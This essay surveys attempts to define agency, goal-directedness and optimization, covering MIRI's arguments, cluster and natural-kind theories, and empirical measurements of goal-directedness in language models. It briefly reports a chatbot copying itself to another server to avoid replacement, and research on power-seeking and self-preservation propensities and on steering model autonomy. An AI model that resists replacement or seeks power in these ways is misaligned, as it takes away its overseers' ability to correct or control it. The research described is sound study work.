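# Whether goals, agency and optimization can be exactly defined

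## What a definition of agency is supposed to provide

Agency is the capacity of a system to steer outcomes towards a goal. People have it, most of us would say that animals have it, and stones do not. Philosophy, economics and computer science all use the term, usually alongside two related ones. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system organises its behaviour around bringing about some outcome. Optimization is a process that reliably pushes part of the world into a small set of states that rank high by some standard, as a chess program pushes the board towards checkmate. All three definitions use words like "steer" and "goal" that are no clearer than the words they explain. This does no harm for most purposes, but some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend, think it could be fatal in their case.

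### The argument from confusion

The demand for a better definition comes mostly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and from people who learned the subject around it. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) uses "deconfusion" to mean making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, the best mathematicians of 1700 could not say coherently what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but after Georg Cantor an undergraduate could. MIRI's staff thought that "optimization" and "aiming" were still as poorly understood as infinity was before Cantor. They also thought that people could build a powerful AI without coherent versions of these ideas. Evolution, for instance, produced human brains without any model of what a brain is, and those brains went on to pursue ice cream and birth control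 rather than what natural selection had favoured them for.

The short form of the demand is a slogan. *We are confused about agency*, an essay by a researcher in the same circle who doubts the slogan, reports that people usually offer it as a reason to delay AI until certain mathematics exists. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems may become powerful enough that a badly aimed one would be a catastrophe.
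2. Developers can build such systems without knowing what goals, if any, the systems have.
3. Aiming them reliably takes concepts of agent, goal and optimizer that hold up when a powerful system pushes on them, and the present concepts do not.
4. There is something exact to find: a statement that settles, for every system, whether or how far it is an agent, without further judgement.
5. Researchers can find it, and apply it to real machines, in time.
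6. So they should find it first, and developers should wait.

The fourth premise is the one at issue.

John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* illustrates the third well. Engineers design a device so that the radio signal leaking out of it has zero correlation with the signals inside, but an adversary reads the inside signals anyway, using subtler statistics. For example, suppose the inside signal is −1, 0 or 1, equally often, and the leak is its square. The correlation is zero because the positive and negative halves cancel, but anyone who picks up a leak of 0 knows that the inside signal was 0. Mutual information, which measures all the information one signal carries about another, is about 0.92 bits here, and a design that forced it to zero would have been safe against any adversary. Wentworth calls a formulation this robust a "True Name", and wants one for goals and optimizers.

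Secrecy turned out to have a True Name, but the case that agency has one too rests mainly on precedent. MIRI cites James Clerk Maxwell, who turned Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electromagnetism into three lines of mathematics. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, cites the theory of computation, which Alan Turing and others worked out largely by thinking, and expects similarly "nature-carving" concepts for powerful optimizers. A commenter on Altair's essay objects that computation may be a one-off, and that people remember the formalizations that worked and forget the rest. Another commenter answers that most experiments are forgotten too, and that the few conceptual successes account for a large share of scientific progress. These precedents are a decent reason to try, but they fall well short of establishing premise 4, since a list of successes cannot show how often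 the search succeeds.

Not everyone who makes the demand needs premise 4, as Rice and Manheim (2022) show in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*. (Highly Reliable Agent Designs is a name for MIRI's programme.) They reduce the case to a Boolean formula. AI safety has to matter, safety work on ordinary machine learning has to look unpromising, and at least one of three further things has to hold:

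- even an imprecise theory of rationality would help;
- researchers can find a precise theory and use it to build an aligned AI;
- researchers can find a theory precise enough to predict arbitrary agents.

Only the last two options require something exact to exist. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher whom Rice and Manheim quote, takes the first. He doubts that there is "a true notion of intelligence out there in the world", but he works on the foundations of agency because accepting this doesn't resolve his confusion.

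The alignment researchers Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano, both well known in the field, are among those who reject premise 4 outright. Shah expects MIRI's theories to stay too imprecise to build further theory on, and Christiano, according to a colleague's summary of his views, expects the details of good reasoning to be "messy". Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, challenged premise 5 instead. He noted that an exact theory of an ideal agent already exists in AIXI, a mathematical agent with unlimited computing power, but that it does not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems.

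### A mouse and some cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example that illustrates most of the vocabulary. A mouse sits in the middle of a row of squares. Cheese lies to the left or right with equal probability. The mouse observes which side the cheese is on, then moves left or right.

The environment is everything outside the mouse that affects the result, namely the squares, the cheese and the probability that the cheese is on each side. A policy is a rule that gives a system's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each history of inputs. "Go towards the cheese with probability 0.8" is a policy. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A mouse with the policy above has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6,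 compared with 0 for a mouse that moves at random and 1 for a mouse that always goes towards the cheese.

Reward, which is easy to confuse with utility, is a number that a training procedure feeds to a learning system. A programmer training a simulated mouse might give +1 each time it reaches the cheese, and the training algorithm then makes the moves that led there more likely. Reward is therefore part of a policy's history, while a utility function describes the policy's goal, if it has one. Policies with different goals can earn the same reward. If the cheese in training is always yellow, a mouse that heads for cheese and a mouse that heads for anything yellow collect identical rewards, so you can't tell from the reward record which one you have. Premise 2 is about this difference between reward and utility.

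The example also assumes a boundary between the mouse and the grid. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, object that the usual models of rational action all make this kind of assumption, treating the agent as if it acted on its environment from outside. A real agent is a physical part of the world it acts on, smaller than that world, and made of parts that can work against each other. A full definition of agency would have to specify the boundary between the agent and the rest of the world.

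### Five ways to be inexact

"Agency has no exact definition" could mean several things, and they do not all hurt premise 4.

The claim that agency cannot be exactly defined could mean that the word has borderline cases. You can know every fact about a stool with a two-inch backrest and still be unable to say whether it is a chair, because usage never settled the question. The claim could also mean that agency is a matter of degree, like the heat of a cup of tea, which cools from hot to tepid with no exact moment at which it stops being hot. Or the word may be ambiguous, as "light" is when it can describe either a suitcase's weight or its colour. An estate agent, for example, is an agent in a sense unrelated to optimization. Asking the speaker which sense they mean usually resolves the ambiguity.

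In other cases, whether a description is true depends on the observer's standpoint. A pharmacy on the left side of the street is on the right for anyone walking the other way. Agency would be similar if the philosopher Daniel Dennett is right that a system has goals to the extent that an observer can predict it well by assuming it has them. Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance.

Finally, a concept may have several equally good precise versions. If nine people earn $20,000 a year and a tenth person earns $1 million, their typical income is $118,000 by the mean and $20,000 by the median. Both measures are exact, but someone who says "typical" often has neither in mind, so asking her what she meant won't settle which to use.

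A property can be exact even if it comes in degrees or depends on a standpoint. Physicists replaced "hot" and "cold" with temperature, which comes in degrees, and any two people with good thermometers agree on it. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train moving at 30 has a velocity of 1 relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the track. There is no further fact about how fast she is really going, but her velocity is exact once the frame is specified, and addition converts one value into the other. So premise 4 can be true even if agency comes in degrees or depends on who is looking. These features become a problem for the premise if nobody can supply the scale or say what the frame includes. For agency, a reference frame would have to fix at least the boundary of the system, the variables that describe it, what counts as a goal and what counts as adapting. This list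 is much longer than the one for velocity, and it may not be complete.

Borderline cases with no underlying scale are more damaging, as are rival precise definitions that disagree. For computation, the rival definitions agree. Turing's machines and Alonzo Church's lambda calculus look very different but define the same computable functions, which is much of the reason people think there was something to discover. If precise definitions of agency classify ordinary cases differently, someone has to choose between them for a purpose, and premise 4 is doubtful as written.

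### Four things a formalism might deliver

People who ask for a definition can want different things. The most demanding want necessary and sufficient conditions, like those for "prime number". In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan asks for something close to this. He wants an objective definition of optimization that a programmer could check from a program's source code without running it, partly so that people can avoid running dangerous optimizers. In a later review of the post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition.

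A numerical measure has to meet fewer requirements. MacDermott and colleagues score a policy by how much better they can predict it by assuming a given goal than by guessing. Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Guessing evenly between left and right gives an average log-probability of ln 0.5 = −0.69. The best prediction that assumes the mouse is after cheese, with some allowance for error, gives 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice. The measure doesn't include a threshold score at which a mouse becomes an agent.

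A third sort of product is a theorem about an idealised case, and MIRI has defended this sort at the greatest length. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which MIRI published, researchers in a world without Newtonian mechanics want to reach the Moon. They study a perfect cannonball circling a perfectly spherical, airless Earth, though no real rocket will ever meet those conditions. They argue that people who cannot solve the easy version have no hope of solving the hard one, and that anyone who can prove a rocket would reach the Moon if there were no air might then add steering jets. Their argument is fair, but it depends on the idealisation keeping the part that matters, as the airless Earth keeps gravity, and nobody yet knows which part that is for agency.

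The last possibility is a practical test. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing the effects of a system's actions, letting the system learn of the change, and checking whether it adapts its policy. The paper counts the system as an agent if it would adapt. In its example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right to get cheese. The mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. The experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. Choosing left now gets the cheese with probability 0.70, so the mouse passes the test if it switches to left.

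How much of this is needed for alignment depends on the aim. Rice and Manheim distinguish building an agent from the ground up, which requires a theory that covers at least one safe AI, from predicting whatever agents appear, which requires a theory that covers all of them. An idealised theorem could conceivably be enough for a builder, who can choose a machine that fits it. Someone given an opaque neural network needs a measure or test that works on systems designed without the theory in mind.

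### Six test cases

Six systems are enough to separate most of the proposals.

- A falling stone ends up on the ground from almost any starting point, and hardly anyone thinks that it is trying to. Kenton and colleagues have a trickier stone, one that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. It is ideal for stopping the water, by accident, and it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.
- A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature. Swap the heater for a cooler and it carries on switching the thing on when the room is cold, so it fails the adaptation test. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes.
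- A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than no cap would. On a definition that looks only at results it is therefore optimizing the amount of water in the bottle. Filan thinks this is plainly wrong, since the cap is a rigid object and whatever optimizing took place happened in its design.
- A chess program wins however you move. Nate Soares of MIRI, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, counts this as "want-like behavior in the behaviorist sense", and as a matter of degree. The title of another essay, *Chess bots do not have goals*, states the opposite view. Its author sees no argument that a program trained to win on a board would try to win anything in the real world.
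- A mouse is the easy case, or ought to be. A definition that excludes a living mouse looking for food has probably gone wrong somewhere.
- A language model is a neural network trained first to predict text. In July 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told a London audience about a chatbot that learned researchers were going to replace it and copied itself to another server. He concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". The magazine asks whether a machine can want anything at all. The adaptation test gives an awkward answer for trained networks in general. Kenton and colleagues hold that a policy learned by trial and error and then frozen is usually not an agent, because it can no longer adapt to a change in what its actions do, while the training process that produced it is one.

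## Agency as a concept held together by overlapping features

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in 1953 that no single feature, such as competition or rules, is common to all games. Patience has only one player, so nobody competes, and a child who throws a ball against a wall and catches it has no way of winning. But patience uses cards, as poker does; poker has winners, as tennis does; and the child's ball game needs some of the skills of tennis. Wittgenstein called this pattern family resemblance and described it as "a complicated network of similarities overlapping and criss-crossing" (quoted in Laurence and Margolis, *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, 1999).

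Suppose four things have the features AB, BC, CD and DE. Each shares a feature with the next, but no feature belongs to all four, and the first and last have none in common. A word for all four would be a cluster concept, one that applies when enough of a set of features are present and none of them is individually required. If "agent" is such a word, there is no feature that all agents share.

### What people know about furniture

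Wittgenstein had no data on overlapping features, but Rosch and Mervis (1975) collected some in *Family Resemblances*. They chose 20 members of each of six everyday categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. The furniture, for example, ranged from obvious members such as chairs to doubtful ones such as telephones. Each of 400 psychology students saw six items, one per category, and had a minute and a half to list the attributes of each. Two judges then removed plainly false attributes and added any that had obviously been left out.

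Four of the six categories had one attribute that was true of all 20 members, and the other two had none. Even these shared attributes were often useless for a definition. For example, "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of bread.

Rosch and Mervis then scored each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, and added up the scores of each item's attributes. A chair gets a high total because many other pieces of furniture share its attributes. They compared these totals with an earlier study's ratings of how well each item fitted people's idea of the category. The two orderings nearly matched, with rank correlations (1 means identical orderings) ranging from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

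Students who heard about the result tended not to believe it. They were sure that all furniture must have many things in common, even when they couldn't name one without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis argue convincingly that people think of a category's most typical members, which really are alike, and assume that the rest are alike too. The five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical (horse, blimp, skates, wheelbarrow and elevator) had two. Rosch and Mervis did not test the word "agent", but the same thing could easily happen with it. Anyone who pictures a person or a cat will find goals, plans and spontaneous movement together, and may conclude that they are a single property.

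### Scoring a chicken

Psychologists built these findings into what they call prototype theory. On this theory, a concept is a record of the properties that its members tend to have, and something falls under the concept if it is similar enough to the record. Laurence and Margolis set out a common way of measuring similarity:

similarity = a × (shared features) − b × (features only the concept has) − c × (features only the thing has)

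The weights a, b and c can vary, and so can the weights of individual features. For example, the concept of a bird might have six features: it flies, sings, lays eggs, is small, nests in trees and eats insects. If every weight is 1, a robin scores 6 because it has all six features. A chicken has only one of them, laying eggs, so it scores 1 − 5 = −4.

A graded score explains why people find it natural to rank examples. In one experiment, people rated apples 1.3 as fruit, figs 4.7 and olives 6.2, on a scale where 1 is the best example. People are also quicker to confirm that an apple is a fruit than that a pomegranate is. To get a yes or no, the theory adds a cut-off, and perhaps a margin around it where people give no verdict. But a cut-off of zero would exclude chickens, which are definitely birds, so something can be a clear member of a category without being a typical one.

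### Two agents with one feature in common

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes agency along five dimensions, which are goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Goal-directedness, at its most basic, means that the system keeps aiming for certain states in many different situations. Autonomy is the ability to start acting without prompting and, at higher levels, to learn instead of relying on built-in knowledge. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world directly. Intentionality means acting for reasons, which on Dung's account probably requires some ability to reflect on them.

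Suppose that a system counts as an agent if it has at least three of these features to some degree, a threshold that Dung does not set. A bacterium has goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy because it moves away from noxious substances, does so unprompted, and changes its surroundings directly. It doesn't plan or reflect. An advanced chatbot might pursue the goal of giving good financial advice, plan decades ahead and examine its own reasons, but run only when someone types a question and produce only text. It would have goal-directedness, planning and intentionality. Both systems would count as agents, though goal-directedness is the only feature they share.

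Two agents can't differ more than this under that rule. If a concept has n features and requires k of them, any two members share at least 2k − n, which here is 6 − 5 = 1. If the rule required three features out of six, two agents could share none. If it required four out of five, they would share at least three.

A rule like "at least three of these five features" is exact if each feature is. It amounts to a definition with ten alternatives, one for each way of choosing three features from five. So a cluster concept can be exact. If agency is inexact, that is because nobody has settled the list of features, their weights or the cut-off, and there may be no fact that favours one choice over another.

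Dung responds by giving each system a profile across the five dimensions instead of a total score. On this view, it may make no sense to ask which of two systems has more agency. People with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, score high on every dimension except efficacy, so comparing them with the bacterium on a single scale would be silly.

### Five lists

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) give the strictest list of conditions for agency. They thought that a loose concept had been useful but that it was time for a deeper one. An agent must meet three conditions: it must be distinguishable from its environment (individuality), be an active source of its interactions with that environment (asymmetry), and regulate those interactions in relation to norms (normativity). From these they define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates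 its exchanges with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. Even simple protocells, primitive relatives of living cells, qualify. In *Situated Agency*, McGann (2014) treats the three conditions as necessary and sufficient, which makes this a conventional definition rather than a cluster, although some critics argue that each condition depends on a choice of reference frame. A chess program would presumably fail because it does nothing to sustain itself, whereas Dung uses a chess engine as an example of minimal goal-directedness.

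Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, wanted to know whether advanced AI systems would seek power, so his list is about thinking and not about staying alive. It has six traits:

- self-awareness, or understanding that one is part of the world and affects it
- planning, which includes considering a wide range of long plans
- consequentialism, or choosing plans by the value of their outcomes
- scale, or sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future
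- coherence, or being unified behind a single plan
- flexibility, or changing plans as circumstances change

Each feature on Ngo's list is a matter of degree. A calculator probably has none of them, and a satnav is slightly consequentialist because it reroutes drivers around traffic. Ngo doesn't claim that the list is precise or complete.

A literature review on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, covers five topics: what goals are, explainability (whether assuming a goal helps to predict the system), generalization to new circumstances, far-sightedness and competence. Each topic was meant to provide a test for any future definition of goal-directedness, not to replace a definition. The review notes that far-sightedness comes up in almost everything alignment researchers write on the subject but less often elsewhere, which suggests that such lists of features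 partly reflect what the people who write them worry about.

The most recent list of features, in Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026), is for commercial software. They report that "AI agent" still has no widely accepted definition. OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks on a user's behalf, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. An ordinary script that files your expenses every month arguably fits OpenAI's definition, but it doesn't fit Anthropic's because it contains no language model. Lassiter and Bent sort existing tests of AI agents under five dimensions of "agenticness": environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, which means staying consistent across memory, context and intent.

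Some of these tests are exact. A common score for navigation gives zero for failing to reach the target, and otherwise divides the length of the shortest route by the length of the route taken. A robot that walks 20 metres when the shortest route is 10 metres scores 0.5. The scores are then averaged over all attempts. But no one has said how well a system must navigate to count as an agent.

The table matches up the entries that seem to be about the same thing. Some of the matches are loose.

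| Feature | Barandiaran and colleagues | Ngo | Dung | Alignment Forum review | Lassiter and Bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals or norms | normativity | consequentialism | goal-directedness | what goals are | goal-directed behaviour |
| Adapting to change | part of the final definition | flexibility | part of autonomy | generalization | learning and adaptation |
| Acting unprompted | asymmetry | – | autonomy | – | autonomy |
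| Affecting the surroundings | asymmetry | – | efficacy | – | environmental interaction |
| Looking ahead | – | planning, scale | planning | far-sightedness | – |
| Unity | individuality | coherence | – | – | temporal coherence |
| Understanding oneself or one's reasons | – | self-awareness | intentionality | – | – |
| Predictable from a goal | – | – | part of goal-directedness | explainability | – |
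| Success | – | – | – | competence | part of goal-directed behaviour |

Goals and adaptation appear on every list, but "goals" means different things on different lists. Dung's minimal sense, borrowed from Dennett, requires only that a system be usefully predictable from a goal. Ngo's consequentialism requires the system to compare plans by their outcomes, and for Lassiter and Bent goal-directed behaviour includes forming and understanding objectives. A bacterium has goals in Dung's minimal sense but probably not in the other two. Defining agency as the adaptive pursuit of goals, which would be close to the adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues, would therefore leave "goals" unexplained, although a definition of agency was supposed to explain that word.

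### Tables and democracy

In a comment on another researcher's plan for defining goal-directedness, Ngo wrote that we shouldn't expect a formal definition of agency, "just like there's no formal definition of tables or democracy". He gave two more examples, knowledge and morality, which philosophers have tried to formalise for centuries. He would treat agency as a nebulous cluster of traits, work out which traits are most useful to include and how they interact, and then do the same for each trait.

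He also explained how this could help with safety. Dangerous AI systems would probably share certain kinds of thinking, such as making long-term plans and pursuing resources or self-preservation as a means to other ends. Without having to decide which systems are agents, researchers could look for traits that add much danger but little usefulness, then design training that keeps those traits from developing.

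The other researcher accepted much of this but thought that goal-directedness probably had a core, close to the human case, which people could adapt to different uses. He took this approach from Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell who has written formal accounts of knowledge and causation. Halpern starts from a core idea and adjusts it to the problem at hand, even if the result looks odd next to ordinary usage. The researcher also pointed out that nobody yet understands the dangerous traits well enough to train against them.

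Ngo's comparison of agency to concepts like tables and democracy, which have no formal definitions, is a reasonable guess but a weak argument. Heat and computation turned out to have exact counterparts, and the comparison gives someone who thinks agency resembles heat no reason to reconsider. Knowledge is also an awkward example for Ngo, because Halpern's work shows that a formal account can be useful without capturing everything people mean by the word.

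### A better odd number

People would surely rate a mouse a better example of an agent than a thermostat. We would expect such graded judgements if agency were a cluster concept, so they might seem to suggest that agency has no exact definition.

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested this kind of inference by running the same experiments on concepts that do have definitions. They used four ordinary categories (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and four that are supposed to be well defined (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure). In the first experiment, people rated how good an example each item was. They gave graded ratings for all eight categories, and rated 8 a better even number than 34. In the second experiment, people checked whether items belonged to a category, and were faster with the better examples for both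 kinds of category.

To test whether earlier participants had just been confused about even numbers, Armstrong and colleagues asked new participants in a third experiment whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. All of them said that being an even number was all or nothing, but they still gave graded ratings when they then rated the examples. Laurence and Margolis report that many participants thought being a fruit was all or nothing too.

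Graded judgements don't show that a concept lacks an exact definition. Armstrong and colleagues discuss one possible explanation, a "dual theory" in which a concept has a core that determines what falls under it and a separate procedure for recognising examples quickly. For even numbers, the core is divisibility by two. For agents, the quick procedure might look for features such as unprompted movement, while the core is something else. Laurence and Margolis don't find dual theories convincing as a general account, because most concepts don't seem to have a definition that could serve as the core. Armstrong and colleagues doubted that lists of features could describe mental categories in general.

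Asking people directly whether things belong to a category gives better evidence of inexact boundaries. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 Princeton students to judge 540 pairs of a thing and a category in two sessions. The students disagreed with one another on the borderline pairs, and some changed their minds between sessions. That wouldn't happen if they were asked whether 34 is even. Experts' disagreements about agency look more like the students' disagreements, since experts disagree about whether a chess program wants to win and not merely about how typical it is. But disagreement about membership can also come from ignorance. Two doctors may argue over whether a patient has measles even though nothing about measles is vague.

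Defenders of the cluster view can reply more simply to the odd-number result by asking for agency's hidden definition. Armstrong and colleagues chose concepts whose definitions people know and can readily state, but nobody has produced a definition of agency that other researchers accept. Barandiaran and colleagues' definition comes closest in form, but it ties agency to self-maintenance and so leaves out most of the software that Lassiter and Bent's tests cover. Computer scientists have used "agent" in conflicting senses since the 1970s, according to Lassiter and Bent, and the companies selling agents in 2026 still don't agree on what the word means.

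This is stronger evidence than the typicality ratings, but its weight depends on whether a definition should be sought among visible features, and it may not be found there. Most people who know of smallpox recognize it by its fever and skin eruptions. Laurence and Margolis point out that these are effects of the disease, not what it consists in, so either can occur without the other. The features on the five lists might also be symptoms, in which case the thing to define would be whatever causes them to occur together.

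## Kinds whose features cluster for a causal reason

The symptoms of smallpox occur together because a single virus causes them all. In the late 1980s the philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that many scientific categories work in much the same way, and called them homeostatic property clusters. The features of such a cluster tend to occur together, although any one of them may be missing. A causal mechanism keeps them together, either by producing them all or because having some makes it easier to have the others. If a new case has a few of the features, we can therefore expect it to have most of the rest. Species are the standard example. Shared ancestry and interbreeding keep a tiger's features together, though a tiger can be born without stripes.

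Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, called Boyd's account the best recent contribution to the doctrine of natural kinds, which are categories that reflect how the world is and not just how we find it convenient to sort things. He contrasted the account with family resemblance, which involves no mechanism.

### What the mechanism adds

Suppose the five features in the three-out-of-five rule for agents are independent and each occurs in half of all systems. If you find two of them in a new system, the chance of any particular third one is still 50 per cent. Learning that the system counts as an agent helps only a little. It raises the chance of each feature to 69 per cent, but once you have found two, the chance of each remaining one is 57 per cent, because the system needs only one more to qualify.

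Now suppose that half of all systems contain a mechanism that produces each feature with probability 0.9, and that each feature occurs with probability 0.1 in the other half. Each feature still occurs in half of all systems. But finding two of them raises the probability that the mechanism is present to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.99, so the chance of a third rises to 89 per cent. No feature is necessary, and 41 per cent of the systems with the mechanism lack at least one of the five.

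Chemical elements have stricter conditions for membership than Boyd's clusters. An atom is gold if and only if it has 79 protons, and the number of protons explains most of how gold behaves. Philosophers call a property like this an essence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes as a property, or set of properties, that is necessary and sufficient for membership. Boyd's clusters need not have one. A mechanism can work weakly, or produce only three of five features, and then there may be no fact about whether the thing belongs. If agency is such a cluster, researchers have something real to discover, but it may not be an exact definition.

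Agency could also fail Boyd's test and still be a respectable scientific category. Magnus argues in *NK≠HPC* (2014) that a natural kind need not be a homeostatic property cluster, and Ereshefsky and Reydon object in *Scientific kinds* (2014) that the theory neglects many kinds. Boyd's theory is attractive here because it makes a prediction. If agency is a homeostatic property cluster, measuring some agentic features of a new system should let us predict the others.

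### What might hold agency together

Natural selection is the obvious candidate for the cause in animals. An animal that sees food but can't move towards it gains nothing from seeing it, so lineages tend to have sensing, movement and some way of connecting them, or none of these. It is less clear which living things selection turns into agents. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, discuss a recent proposal that cells and tissues, as well as whole organisms, are agents with agendas. They accept that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than step-by-step ones and can suggest hypotheses, which is roughly what you would want from a kind that supports predictions.

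Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, could similarly cause features to cluster in machines. If the training tasks require planning, persistence and memory together, a system that improves at them will probably acquire all three. But this depends on the tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) rates the Go program AlphaGo as intermediate in autonomy but low in generality, since it only plays Go, and rates ChatGPT-3.5 as fairly general.

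The features might also cluster because they reinforce each other, whatever produced them. Suppose a system remembers each step of a plan with probability 0.9. It will remember all of a ten-step plan only 35 per cent of the time, so long plans are hardly worth making. If the probability rises to 0.99, it will remember the whole plan 90 per cent of the time. Better memory makes planning more useful, and a system that plans has more use for its memory.

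This last mechanism matters most for anyone who wants a single theory of agency. Natural selection shapes mice, and training on tasks such as coding shapes language models, but both do worse when they forget their plans.

### Models that don't bother to measure

The most careful attempt to measure one agentic feature across language models comes from Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". The score is:

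goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its capabilities − random result)

A model that acts at random scores 0 and one that does its best scores 1, even if its best is poor.

The models worked in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. There were four main tasks:

- Information Gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10 per cent.
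- Cognitive Effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as nearly equal as possible.
- Plan and Execute: do the same, but also build the towers, while a fifth of the model's actions go wrong at random and a fifth of the status updates include an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- Combined: do all this without being given the heights.

In the tallest-tower task with five blocks, for example, two blocks picked at random total 15 cm on average, and the two tallest total 17.5 cm. A model that could measure perfectly but averaged 16.5 cm would score 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. If it measured so poorly that it could average only 17 cm at best, it would score 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 for the same towers. Everitt and colleagues estimated the best average a model could achieve by testing its skills separately, such as by asking for the height of a single block, and then simulating a model that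 used those skills fully.

They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but both seemed to fall a little short on Information Gathering and the Combined task. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built the towers without taking any more.

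The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The score adjusts for differences in skill, so this can't simply be because better models do everything better, which is the usual worry about correlations between tests. But the evidence comes from eight old models in one toy world, and Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks across tens of domains.

A bigger problem for testing Boyd's account is that the four tasks mostly measure the same feature. Their results show that this feature is stable, but not that it occurs together with others. Everitt and colleagues also tested something closer to a second feature, persistence, by giving models a 15-block tower that fell down partway through the task and checking whether they rebuilt it. The models' order matched again, except for the Gemini models, which were three of the eight.

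### Do agentic traits come together?

Later studies measure more traits, with mixed results. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed 27,803 records of agents at work, covering 80 models and 12 kinds of task. They used factor analysis to look for groups of behaviours that rise and fall together from model to model, and found two among the agents' actions. One characterises planful models, which keep stating what they will do next, and the other characterises deliberate models, which analyse what they have just seen before they act.

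The method forces the two groups to be uncorrelated, so the split alone is weak evidence that they are separate traits. But newer models are more planful (r = 0.42, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and slightly less deliberate (r = −0.24). Planfulness also correlates with success at tasks (r = 0.38), while deliberation barely does (r = 0.06). Planfulness and deliberation therefore look like separate traits, although most people's idea of an agent would include both.

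A single model can also be strong in one feature and weak in another. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B in simulated mazes. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached its goal every time. When the door was removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. The model was very good at using means to an end but rather bad at ignoring distractions, an ability that Everitt and colleagues list among the hallmarks of goal-directedness in people.

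The best evidence for a tight cluster comes from changing a model's internal activity. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tried to increase five traits separately in one model: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference. Increasing autonomy cut the model's questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised its other actions from 0.30 to 2.10. But all five adjustments mostly moved the model along a single scale, from asking the user to acting alone, and even increasing deference made it ask less.

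If this holds for other models, it is a difficulty for the proposal in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) to use separate sliders for how rigid an agent's preferences are, how independently it works and how long it persists. However, Yap's measures overlap. A run counts as autonomous if the model never asks the user anything and as deferential if it ever does, so a change in one score necessarily changes the other. The adjustments for persistence and risk-taking also failed to produce the intended behaviour.

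Power-seeking, resource acquisition and self-preservation make a better test. Alignment researchers have long expected the three to go together because each is useful for almost any goal. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, raised one trait at a time in three models and measured how the others changed. Power-seeking and resource acquisition belonged to the same group, with loadings of 0.81 and 0.51 (a loading near 1 means a trait moves closely with its group). Narcissism also belonged to that group, with a loading of 0.86. Self-preservation belonged to no group, and its loading on the nearest one was −0.07.

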